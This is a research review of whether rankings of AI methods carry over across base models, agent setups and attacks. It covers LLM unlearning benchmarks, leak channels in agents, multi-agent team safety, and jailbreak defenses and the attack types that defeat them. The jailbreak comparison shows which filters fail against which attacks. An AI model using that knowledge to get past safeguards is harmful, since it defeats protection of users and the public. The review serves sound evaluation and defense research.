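Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, kept the usual metrics but changed the questions. On TOFU, they joined a question about an author the model should forget to one about an author it should remember. Two methods had done well on the remembered authors when the questions came separately: one trains the model to refuse, and the other uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions. Both did much worse on the joined questions because they often refused to answer either half. Gradient ascent, which is GradDiff without its second term, started with a lower score but hardly changed.

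On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in harmless questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better than before, but RMU's accuracy across all the harmless subjects fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. Since RMU's main strength on this benchmark is preserving general knowledge, a ranking based on the altered questions could be quite different. Thaker and colleagues tested only RMU and a hardened version of it, so their results don't show which method would rank first.

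They also built a filter that searches each question and answer for the forgotten authors' full names and returns a refusal if it finds one. On TOFU it blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and left every other answer intact. The filter would come first in almost any ranking that counts only forgetting and utility, even though it removes nothing from the model.

### A competition with a minimum utility

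Public competitions avoid some of these problems because the organizers can keep the test data secret. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning contest in which 24 teams submitted code. The organizers ran it on hidden data with two OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1 billion. The final score was the ordinary average of a forgetting score, a privacy score and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

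Dorna and colleagues say they followed this procedure, but they replaced the ordinary average with a harmonic mean. With the ordinary average, SimNPO would still have come first (0.65), but GradDiff would have risen from last to second (0.59).

In the 7-billion-parameter contest, a minimum for utility decided the winner. Only the first five rows in the table made the official top five.

| Team, 7B | Forgetting | Privacy | MMLU | Average | Harmonic mean |
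|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |

SHA256 had the highest average but missed the organizers' minimum MMLU accuracy of 0.371, three quarters of the original model's. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports that the team's method cut MMLU accuracy by 46%. With a harmonic mean, AILS-NTUA would have beaten SHA256 even without the minimum, and ZJUKLAB and Mr. Snuffleupagus, second and fourth in the official top five, would have swapped places.

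*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership inference and text-overlap scores are not enough to establish successful unlearning. ZJUKLAB had an interest in saying so, since it would have won if privacy had not counted. But the privacy formula does have a weakness, because it gives the same score whether an attack is above or below chance by the same amount. The formula is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the attack's accuracy at ordering pairs of seen and unseen texts and 0.5 is chance. ZJUKLAB's score of 0.048 means a was either 0.976 or 0.024. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign of incomplete removal, but the score alone fits excessive forgetting equally well.

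AILS-NTUA also won the 1-billion-parameter contest, and three teams made the top five at both sizes. SHA256 came second at the smaller size, where the organizers set no minimum for MMLU because the original model scored close to chance. The top five teams at that size all scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU, so utility had almost no effect on their order. Part of the difference between the two leaderboards thus comes from scoring, although the organizers used the same formula for both.

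AILS-NTUA based its winning method on GradDiff's loss. The team used LoRA and mixed the forget set with a large amount of other data. The method's privacy scores of 0.847 and 0.857 suggest that the loss need not cause excessive forgetting, and that GradDiff came last in the TOFU ranking at least partly because of how long and how intensively it was trained.

### Noise from the starting model

Unlearning has two sources of randomness, because a training run first produces the model and an unlearning run then alters it. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, point out that researchers commonly repeat only the unlearning. With I starting models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of a method's average score is

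$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Variance in the results comes from both the starting model and the unlearning run, and more runs on the same starting model reduce only the variance from unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances on image classifiers, with 75 starting models and ten unlearning runs on each. For a method called UNSIR, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images was about 39 from the starting model and 23 from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs on one starting model would therefore give a standard error of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for one run on each of ten starting models.

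The size of this effect varies greatly between methods, and some barely depended on the starting model. Lanyon and colleagues report that the problem extends to language models, where repeating the first stage can be quick. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU took them about ten minutes.

Many unlearning papers include too few repeated runs to distinguish methods with similar scores. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses a single seed and lists this as a limitation. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) finds little variation over three unlearning seeds, but it repeats only its own method, so it can't show how often a competing method would rank above it.

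Large leads seem to survive a change of seed. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), an extra loss term raised SimNPO's overall score on TOFU by 0.100, about thirty times the standard deviation across three seeds. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares its own method, EASE, with SimNPO and one other method over three seeds. EASE had the highest average overall score for all three forget-set sizes, with a standard deviation of at most 0.010. If the noise in the ranking by Dorna and colleagues is similar, the 0.01 gap between SimNPO and RMU is too small to show which is better, but the 0.10 gap between RMU and UNDIAL is probably real. Neither paper clearly reports varying the starting model, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

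### Whether a purpose can fix the score

A defender of rankings could reply that the two TOFU orders don't contradict each other because they rank methods for different purposes. Someone who must delete personal data under privacy law wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. The model should then match the reference model, and forgetting more than that is a fault. For this purpose the score should include privacy, and SimNPO is a reasonable first choice. It has the highest privacy score of the eight methods and loses no utility, so no reasonable minimum for utility would rule it out.

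Removing hazardous knowledge is a different task, because a developer who wants a model to be useless for making weapons has little reason to mind if it knows even less about them than a model that never read about them. Liao and colleagues add that the developer must remove rephrasings and related knowledge as well as particular documents. The score without privacy fits this purpose better, although it does not measure whether further training would restore the knowledge.

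This reply is largely right, but the order still depends on other choices once the purpose is fixed. Suppose a developer working on hazards sets a minimum for utility, then picks the method with the most forgetting among those that meet it. On the TOFU scores, the developer would pick GradDiff with a minimum of 0.75, AltPO with 0.90, and NPO with 0.97.

The test also has to match the purpose. TOFU, which tests whether a model forgets invented authors, is a poor guide to how well a method removes dangerous biology knowledge. GradDiff leads RMU by 0.87 to 0.53 on TOFU with privacy left out, but on WMDP's biology task RMU leads by 0.62 to 0.40, measured by the harmonic mean of the unlearning and MMLU scores. After Liao and colleagues applied GradDiff to the biology task, the model's MMLU accuracy was 27%, compared with 57% for RMU, and it answered a question about the founding of Israel with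 a string of slashes and asterisks. They ran GradDiff with default settings on a different, 7-billion-parameter model, so the choice of task may not be the only reason for the reversal.

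## Does the order hold across base models and in deployed agents?

The effect of the base model is easier to see when the task stays the same. Yu and colleagues ran the same unlearning methods on one task with three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. They also changed the software around each model to test it as an agent that looks things up before it answers, instead of having it reply directly.

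### The agent, its six channels and the score

The task uses 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer. In the main test, Yu and colleagues trained each model on these details, and the unlearning methods then had to remove the details of 1,000 people and keep those of the other 4,000. The agent works in a loop called ReAct. It writes a thought, calls a tool such as an encyclopedia search or a record lookup, reads the result, and repeats this for up to six rounds until it writes a final answer in a fixed format.

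A query counts as leaked if the secret appears in any of six channels: the agent's thoughts, the text it sends to a tool, the tool calls and their results, the documents a search returns, the final answer, and a summary that the experimenters request afterward. Fewer than six matter in practice, because the tool-call channel includes the text sent to the tool, and the search channel stayed empty throughout the main experiments.

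The score for a method is

$$K = (1-L)\,(1-|R|)\,(1-B).$$

L is the leak rate for people the model should forget, with partial credit for partial leaks, such as the city but not the street. R is the change in how much the agent reveals about everyone else. B is the increase in the share of broken runs, in which the agent fails to finish in the required format. On Llama, a method called Cha cut the leak rate from 0.75 to 0.35, but R was −0.46 because the model also lost many facts it should have kept. Cha scored 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the untreated agent.

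A score is therefore hard to interpret without the untreated agent's score on the same base model, which is 0.49 on Mistral and just over 0.2 on the other two. A model also loses points on R whether it recalls more or less about the people it should remember.

### A high correlation with three winners

The 64% share for the choice of method and the 24% share for its interaction with the base model come from 54 results, one for every combination of six methods, three base models and three seeds. The base model alone accounts for 9%, and the seeds account for the remaining 3% or so. After adjusting for the number of independent comparisons behind each share, the interaction's standard deviation is roughly three times that of the noise, so extra seeds would help little. The seeds vary the test queries, but it is unclear whether they also vary the unlearning run, so the true noise may be larger.

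Between any two base models, the rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.94. That sounds like close agreement, yet a repaired version of UNDIAL won on Llama with 0.343, RMU won on Mistral with 0.753, and WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, won on Qwen with 0.496. These facts are compatible because, for six methods, the formula for rho becomes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}.$$

Swapping two adjacent methods moves each by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and rho is 0.94. Swapping the two worst methods lowers rho by the same amount as swapping the two best. A rho of 0.77 corresponds to a sum of 8, as when the first and third methods trade places.

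Suppose the bottom three methods never move and the top three finish as follows:

| Base model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | UNDIAL | RMU | WGA |
| Mistral | RMU | WGA | UNDIAL |
| Qwen | WGA | RMU | UNDIAL |

The three correlations are then 0.83 between Llama and Mistral, 0.94 between Mistral and Qwen, and 0.77 between Llama and Qwen. This made-up example has the same winners as the published results and exactly the same range.

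The correlations are even weaker evidence about the order within the top group than this suggests. If three methods always beat the other three, and chance alone decides the order within each group, rho still averages 0.77. Something like this may have happened here. All three winners run in the OpenUnlearning toolkit, and the toolkit's other three methods in the study, SimNPO, SatImp and SOUL, broke the agent on every base model in a larger comparison. If those are the six methods in the grid, the high correlations mostly reflect the gap between the three winners and the three methods that broke the agent.

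A separate comparison of five simpler methods, with published scores for each, shows the same pattern. NPO+KL is NPO with an added penalty for drifting from the original model on the facts to be kept, and IDK trains the model to say "I don't know". The table gives the score and, in brackets, the share of broken runs.

| Recipe | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.445 (31%) | 0.317 (55%) | 0.501 (10%) |
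| NPO+KL | 0.350 (45%) | 0.566 (0%) | 0.226 (33%) |
| IDK | 0.184 (98%) | 0.301 (45%) | 0.700 (9%) |
| GradDiff | 0.109 (94%) | 0.251 (73%) | 0.000 (100%) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.093 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.070 (100%) |
| Untreated | 0.231 (46%) | 0.486 (0%) | 0.231 (37%) |

GradDiff and gradient ascent rank in the bottom two on every model, while each of the other three ranks first on one. A developer who chose NPO because it ranked first on Llama would get a worse score on Mistral than if they had left the model unchanged.

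### Moving a winner to another model

The full leaderboard has twenty published methods, tested with one seed. It labels a method as broken when at least half of the agent's runs fail, either on the people to forget or on the people to keep. These are the winners and some of the other methods:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.763 | broken | broken |
| RMU | broken | 0.726 | 0.530 |
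| LoKU | broken | broken | 0.743 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 |
| SKU | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| SimNPO | broken | broken | broken |
| Untreated | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |

When the best method on each of the three base models is applied to the other two, five of the six transfers break the agent. In the sixth, RMU ranks fifth of twenty on Qwen. Only ELM and SKU keep the agent running on all three models, and both score below the untreated agent on Mistral, so no method outscores the untreated agent on every model.

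The list of methods to avoid doesn't carry over from Llama to Qwen here either. Sixteen methods broke on Llama, but thirteen of them kept working on Qwen, including LoKU, which ranked first there. The "broken" label is harsh on Llama, though, because the untreated agent already fails in about half its runs. The repaired UNDIAL, which won the six-method grid on Llama, counts as broken on this leaderboard for adding only 7.5 points to that failure rate.

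Comparing Mistral with Qwen is fairer. Eight methods keep the agent running on both, and 11 of their 28 pairs are in opposite order on the two models (rho = 0.33). This correlation is far below the small grid's 0.77 to 0.94, which suggests that the order among usable methods carries over poorly between models.

Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the multiplied score with a gate. To pass, a method had to keep a minimum share of the retained facts and add few broken runs. They then ranked the methods that passed by leak rate alone. The main setting requires a method to keep at least 80% of the retained facts and raise the rate of broken runs by at most 20 points. One method passes on Llama, six on Mistral and ten on Qwen, and only ELM passes on all three. But the gate doesn't require a method to reduce leaks, and five of the six that pass on Mistral leak more than the untreated agent.

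FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, passes only the most lenient gate, and only on Llama. There the model keeps 73% of the retained facts and never reveals a complete secret in any channel, even when Yu and colleagues reword the question or ask it to complete a sentence. Its sentence completions contain plausible but wrong details, so the test can't show whether the real ones are gone. FLAT breaks every run on Mistral and about 85% of runs on Qwen, where the leak rate is still 0.24.

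### Where the secret is stored

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with the secrets in the prompt, a collection of searchable text, or a database instead of in the weights. The table shows how often the untreated agent leaked a secret, counting first only its final answer and then all channels.

| Location | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15% → 68% | 19% → 42% | 20% → 65% |
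| Prompt | 19% → 22% | – | 99% → 99% |
| Searchable text | 20% → 60% | 17% → 35% | 38% → 61% |
| Database | 83% → 86% | 80% → 83% | 36% → 37% |

When the secret is in the weights, nearly all the extra leaks appear in the summary, whereas with searchable text they appear in the results that the tools return. An answer-only test is therefore nearly as good as a full one for a database, but it misses most leaks from Llama's weights. Part of that gap arises because an agent that breaks down gives no final answer to check. Checking all six channels instead of only the answer changed the verdict on a method in 10 of 30 cases for secrets in the weights and in 4 of 27 for secrets in the other locations.

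Ordinary unlearning tests such as TOFU query the model directly, without its tools or records. They detect no leak when the secret is in the prompt or a retrieval store, while the Llama agent leaks it on 22% to 86% of queries. This is more a limit of the tests' scope than an error. An operator can fix the leak by deleting the record, which is simpler than unlearning.

A method's apparent effect also depends on where leaks are measured. StaR filters the agent's reasoning to remove protected details. With real birth dates in the database, it cut leaks in Llama's final answers from 99% to 1%, but 99% of the time the date still appeared in the tool's output, where anyone with access to the agent's logs could read it.

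Agent tests can also rank a method far too high if they count leaks without checking whether the agent still works. IDK lowered the leak rate on Llama to 0.07, largely because 98% of runs broke. The same model still picked the correct detail 95% of the time when asked directly to choose among four options.

ECO, however, ranked first in 10 of 11 combinations of base model and secret location, among the four interventions tested in all locations (one was a random-noise control). It corrupts the person's name before the query reaches the model, so it works wherever the secret is stored. Much of its lead comes from an unrealistic advantage, because Yu and colleagues specified exactly which queries concerned people to forget. A real system would have to predict this with a classifier.

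### Why base models and methods interact

Much of the interaction seems to come from the agent's format. Most unlearning methods train on plain questions and answers, which can stop the model from writing thoughts and tool calls. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on plain questions and answers about people unrelated to the test, with no unlearning, and the agent then broke on 93% of queries. A method's rank on Llama may therefore depend more on how well it preserves the format than on how well it removes the targeted knowledge.

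Base models differ in how reliably they follow this format. Rewording the test question cut the untreated Llama agent's failures from 51% to 29% and raised Qwen's from 33% to 67%, while Mistral's stayed at zero. Some of the apparent interaction with the base model may therefore be an interaction with the prompt's wording. Training on agent transcripts during unlearning would show how much of the change in ranking remains when the format is preserved, but Yu and colleagues did not do this because it would have changed the methods.

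The experiment didn't tune each method, and each model needed its own recipe for memorizing the secrets. FLAT's result on Llama depends on how strongly the model memorized them. Some of the code also differs from the original implementations. SimNPO ranked first on TOFU but collapsed on all three models in this experiment. Poor settings may be the reason, since the toolkit's documented settings didn't reproduce SimNPO's published forgetting result on TOFU.

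### Six preference algorithms inside three model families

Researchers can look for the same interaction inside models trained with preference optimization. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B with six algorithms. They used a judge model to score each model's chat answers on a ten-point scale. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives the chat score, then the probe's accuracy at its best layer.

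| Algorithm | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.84, 77% | 6.33, 84% | 7.35, 89% |
| PPO | 4.94, 77% | 6.23, 85% | 7.37, 89% |
| DPO | 4.70, 77% | 6.45, 80% | 7.39, 85% |
| SimPO | 4.59, 77% | 6.62, 85% | 7.33, 89% |
| GRPO | 4.69, 82% | 6.36, 95% | 7.35, 95% |
| KTO | 4.70, 92% | 6.31, 96% | 7.28, 97% |
| ORPO | 4.70, 77% | 2.12, 79% | 5.41, 85% |

Each base model again has a different winner in chat, but these wins are weak evidence because each score averages only 80 answers. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of each score is about 0.3, which is more than the gap between the best and worst scores on Qwen, excluding ORPO. The chat rankings on Llama and Qwen have a rho of 0.43, but this falls to zero among the five algorithms other than ORPO, which finishes last on both models.

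ORPO lowered Llama's score by over four points but SmolLM's by almost nothing, which is a real difference between base models. But ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, and neither rate was tuned. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO on a larger Llama model, it was among the best methods, so the drop here probably reflects this particular setting.

The order is much steadier when techniques are ranked by how well a probe can read preferences inside the models. KTO and GRPO make preferences easiest to read on all three models, PPO and SimPO change almost nothing, and the probe rankings on Llama and Qwen correlate with a rho of 0.89. But these rankings don't predict behavior. KTO has the best probe accuracy on every model but never the best chat score, while DPO lowers probe accuracy on Llama and Qwen without visibly harming their answers. KTO's lead may also come partly from the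 test data, because Sinha and colleagues took the probe's examples from the version of the dataset each algorithm used for training.

One internal measurement does match the collapse. Sinha and colleagues tracked a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that was highly active before training. ORPO weakened it in Llama and Qwen, where chat scores fell, but not in SmolLM. They ran no causal tests, such as restoring the feature to see whether the answers recover, so the weakening could be a side effect of the damage. They also studied only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The probes show that one algorithm can change different base models in different ways, but they don't yet explain why its rank changes.

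### From one agent to a team

Developers also combine agents into teams, which changes the surrounding software again. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers to find which safety measures would make a team behave as safely as one agent. They made this comparison with five Claude models, each time using the same model for the single agent and every team member.

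In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so at most 14 of the 100 test patients can be treated within the budget. Since 28 of the 100 have sepsis, a program that stays within budget misses at least half the cases. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. The other task was to build a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

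The order of the models by how much safety they lost when working as a team changed completely between tasks. On the sepsis task, Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, lost 59 points of safety, while Sonnet 4.6 lost about one. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview lost the least, 3 points, and the others lost 12 to 17. How safely a model works in a team on one task is therefore weak evidence of how safely it will do so on another.

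The order of the safety measures was steadier. The most reliable measure on both tasks combined a safety document, which the manager writes before work begins, with a safety lead, an agent with authority to fix problems anywhere in the project. A safety lead alone came next on sepsis, though its effect varied across models. Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably helped. The combination also worked best when Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, with an independent ethics lead in place of the safety lead. Even with the combination, Opus 4.6 teams scored 8 points below a single agent on the recommender.

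Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent sticks to its own part and leaves problems with the whole to others. They had a model read every sepsis transcript and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, before and after adjusting for these three behaviors.

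| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| One agent, no team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Having a lead seems to help by getting someone to test the whole program and repair it. The document hardly affects those behaviors and probably makes each agent more cautious, which would explain why the lead and the document work better together. But the adjustment may overstate the role of responsibility, because the model that read the transcripts had already been given the number of sepsis cases each program missed. On the recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

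The combination's first place is also less surprising because it includes two of the methods it was compared with. All five models come from one developer, while the reversals Yu and colleagues found were between models from different developers.

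## Does the order of jailbreak defenses hold across models and attacks?

The ranking of jailbreak defenses mostly holds when only the model changes, but it holds much less well when the attack changes. Most of these defenses work outside the model, which might help their ranking carry over to other models more easily than rankings of unlearning and preference optimization methods. Those methods change the model's weights, which is one reason their results depend so much on the base model.

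### Types of defense and the large comparisons

Run-time defenses include input filters, which check the prompt; output filters, which check the finished answer; and safety reminders, which add instructions or examples of refusals to the prompt. Some input filters are small classifiers, and others are language models that infer the user's intent. The simplest, a perplexity filter, blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Rewriting defenses paraphrase the prompt or alter some of its characters to try to disrupt the jailbreak. A few defenses inspect the model's internal calculations, so they need access to its weights.

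Early papers tested these defenses on their own prompts and with their own definitions of success. *HarmBench* (2024) argued that earlier evaluations lacked breadth, comparability and robust metrics, and tried to standardize evaluation with 18 attack methods and 33 models. It also supplied a trained judge that, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), matches human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does.

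Three later studies compare run-time defenses on a large scale. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) crossed 19 attacks with nine defenses on 49 models. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses in 13 configurations against nine attacks on two models, and scored them on security, efficiency and utility. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) began with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, then ran a smaller set against each other and tested combinations. All three conclude that no defense is best everywhere, but for different reasons. In *PandaGuard*, the strongest defenses use too much computing or reduce answer quality too much to be best overall. *SoK* finds the same kind of trade-off, and the best defense in its tables also varies by attack. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the best defense depends mainly on the attack.

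### Changing the model

The table shows Wang and colleagues' attack success rates, averaged over the nine attacks, with ranks in brackets. The last column ranks the defenses by a composite score that also counts delay, memory and false refusals.

| Defense | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B | Composite rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, input | 13.5% (1) | 15.6% (1) | 13 |
| GuardReasoner, output | 14.1% (2) | 19.2% (3) | 11 |
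| WildGuard, input | 14.3% (3) | 18.5% (2) | 6 |
| GradientCuff, internal | 14.8% (4) | 41.1% (8) | 5 |
| SelfDefend, intent prompt | 15.0% (5) | 19.9% (4) | 3 |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8% (6) | 22.5% (5) | 4 |
| SelfDefend, direct prompt | 16.0% (7) | 24.0% (6) | 8 |
| Prompt Guard, input | 16.3% (8) | 34.3% (7) | 1 |
| GradSafe, internal | 22.4% (9) | 63.9% (13) | 10 |
| Llama Guard, output | 22.5% (10) | 50.3% (9) | 2 |
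| Llama Guard, input | 22.7% (11) | 50.6% (10) | 7 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% (12) | 57.0% (12) | 9 |
| SmoothLLM, rewriting | 30.3% (13) | 53.7% (11) | 12 |

Vicuna is much easier to jailbreak than Llama 3, yet only 10 of the 78 pairs of defenses change order between the two models (tau = 0.74, rho = 0.88). Eight of those pairs include GradientCuff or GradSafe, the two defenses that use the protected model's gradients. Without those two defenses, only two of 55 pairs change order and tau rises to 0.93. Wang and colleagues explain that both defenses rely on the model's own safety training, which is weak in Vicuna. GradSafe let 64% of attacks through on Llama 3 and 99.5% on Vicuna.

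Part of this stability exists because an input filter classifies a fixed prompt the same way whatever model it protects. With both models, for instance, WildGuard let through 3.3% of a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet. The models can still respond differently to those prompts, but the filter has already blocked the rest.

SmoothLLM's last place on Llama 3 may be unreliable because its result on one multi-turn attack looks like a scoring problem. On that attack, SmoothLLM appears to raise the success rate from 23% to 89%. The share of attacks that passed the defense is also exactly 89.3%, which would mean that every attack that got through produced a fully harmful answer. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average would be close to those of Llama Guard and the perplexity filter.

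Luo and Han provide a second test with different attacks and a different judge. They ran 12 single defenses on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, counting WildGuard twice, once as an input filter and once as an output filter. When results are averaged over five attacks, the two models' rankings of the defenses have a tau of 0.76 and a rho of 0.92, and the same six defenses fill the top half on both. This is a mild test because both models are old and easy to jailbreak.

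The two studies also agree fairly well. Both test six of the same defenses in similar form, and the order of these defenses on the two Vicuna models differs in three of 15 pairs (tau = 0.60). One defense whose rank differs is Llama Guard, which Luo and Han tested in a newer version. WildGuard's input filter ranks in the top three on all four models, while the perplexity filter is always in the bottom half.

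Safety reminders carry over less well between models because they work only if the model follows them. In Luo and Han's tests, one attack succeeded 59% of the time on Vicuna with a reminder, but only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5. With examples of refusals added, the rates were 68% and 1%.

### Changing the attack

Most attacks in these studies use text computed by an optimization program, wrap the request in a fixed template, disguise it as a different task, have another model write the prompt, or spread the request over several conversation turns. The table shows how often five attacks succeeded against Vicuna 7B behind each of Luo and Han's input filters.

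| Input filter | Optimized text A | Optimized text B | Style template | Disguise template | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 18% | 18% | 17% | 26% | 62% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% |

Prompt Guard 2 is the best filter against the style template and the worst against optimized text B, while the perplexity filter is the reverse. The tau between the rankings for these two attacks is −0.67, yet each ranking is the same on GPT-3.5. A developer who tested the filters on only one of these attacks would get a ranking that held on another model but was badly wrong for the other attack.

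The pattern is similar across all 12 defenses. Tau between the two models under the same attack averages 0.76 over the five attacks. Tau between two attacks on the same model averages 0.40 over the 20 comparisons and ranges from −0.13 to 0.95. The ranking of defenses therefore depends more on the attack than on the model here, at least for two models this similar.

Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On both Llama 3 and Vicuna, the same six defenses each rank first, alone or tied, against at least one attack. For eight of the nine attacks, at least one defense that ranks first on Llama 3 also ranks first on Vicuna. GuardReasoner's input filter has the best average on Llama 3 but ranks first against only four attacks. Prompt Guard stopped nearly all attempts using three attacks on Vicuna, but a disguise attack still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 78% with no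 defense.

A defense's average score depends on which attacks are included. If a second attack that uses improbable text is added, the perplexity filter moves up the ranking. WildGuard's position depends less on the mix, since it ranks first or second among the four input filters in every column of the table. For a developer who doesn't know which attacks to expect, this consistency may matter more than a small lead in the average.

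### Security against cost

Attack success can also be a poor guide to a defense's overall value. In Wang and colleagues' study, the ranking by attack success on Llama 3 is practically unrelated to the composite ranking (tau of −0.05). GuardReasoner's input filter is first in one and last in the other.

The composite is the plain average of five scores: attack success, delay, extra memory, false refusals and the share of attacks that pass the defense. Each score runs from 0 for the worst defense to 1 for the best. GuardReasoner scores 0 on memory and low on delay, because it writes out its reasoning before deciding. Prompt Guard, a tiny classifier, scores nearly 1 on both. If memory did not count, WildGuard's output filter would overtake Prompt Guard and come first. A company with spare hardware should therefore rank the defenses differently from a company running a model on a phone.

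False refusal rates differ even between versions of the same defense. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, WildGuard blocks over 10% when it checks only the prompt and under 5% when it also checks the answer. SelfDefend's direct version blocks 22%.

Shen and colleagues found similar trade-offs across far more models. Every defense lowered the attack success rate overall, typically by between a third and a half. Paraphrasing and a version of SmoothLLM, both of which rewrite prompts while keeping their meaning, were especially robust. But some defenses used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some lowered answer quality by up to 25%. Having the model check its own answers sharply reduced successful attacks but noticeably lowered quality, while the perplexity filter preserved quality but gave weak protection. Shen and colleagues favor paraphrasing as a compromise.

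Defenses are hard to rank on models that already resist most attacks. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had average attack success rates below 3% without any added defense. Even a perfect defense could lower those rates by less than three percentage points, so differences between good and mediocre defenses may be too small to distinguish from noise.

### The paraphrase result on two models

Paraphrasing behaved quite differently in work by Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. They tested seven open models against five types of attack, then tried four defenses on two of the models:

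| Defense | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Safety reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 5% |

Paraphrasing ties for first on Llama but comes last on Mistral, where it does worse than no defense. The other three defenses keep the same order on both models.

Each figure comes from only 20 prompts. The increase on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The difference between the two models' changes is less likely to be chance, since it is 50 points with a standard error of about 20. But it is the most striking of four such differences, so it probably overstates the real one.

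The judge is a bigger problem because it searched for stock refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and counted refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. In the main test, at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 were such refusals. Some of the nine successes against undefended Llama may also have been refusals, in which case paraphrasing had fewer attacks to block than the table suggests. Niloy and Rahaman call the defense results provisional for this reason.

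Each model also wrote its own paraphrases, whereas Shen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write them for every model they tested. Mistral may have done badly because it paraphrases poorly, even if good paraphrases would help it. Giving both models the same paraphrases would settle this and take very little compute. For now, the result is a good reason to test a rewriting defense on the target model, but weak evidence that such defenses generally fail to carry over to other models.

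### How many tries the attacker gets

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published attack success rates are not comparable because they measure different quantities. For example, one paper may report the share of all attempts that succeed, while another may allow many attempts at each request and report the share of requests for which at least one attempt works.

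The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose defense A leaves every request with a 10% chance of success per attempt, while defense B fails completely on 12% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt, A has the lower rate, 10% against 12%. With ten independent attempts, the rates are

$$A:\ 1-0.9^{10} = 65\%, \qquad B:\ 12\%.$$

In Luo and Han's tables, the order of two defenses reversed when the attacker made more attempts. On Vicuna, the disguise template had a success rate of 15.5% against WildGuard's output filter and 24.8% against Prompt Guard 2 when the attacker tried each of three versions once. After 12 rounds, the rates were 65% and 57%. A likely reason is that Prompt Guard 2 checks only the prompt and gives the same verdict every time, while an output filter must catch a newly written answer on each attempt. The order also reversed on GPT-3.5, but by only one point.

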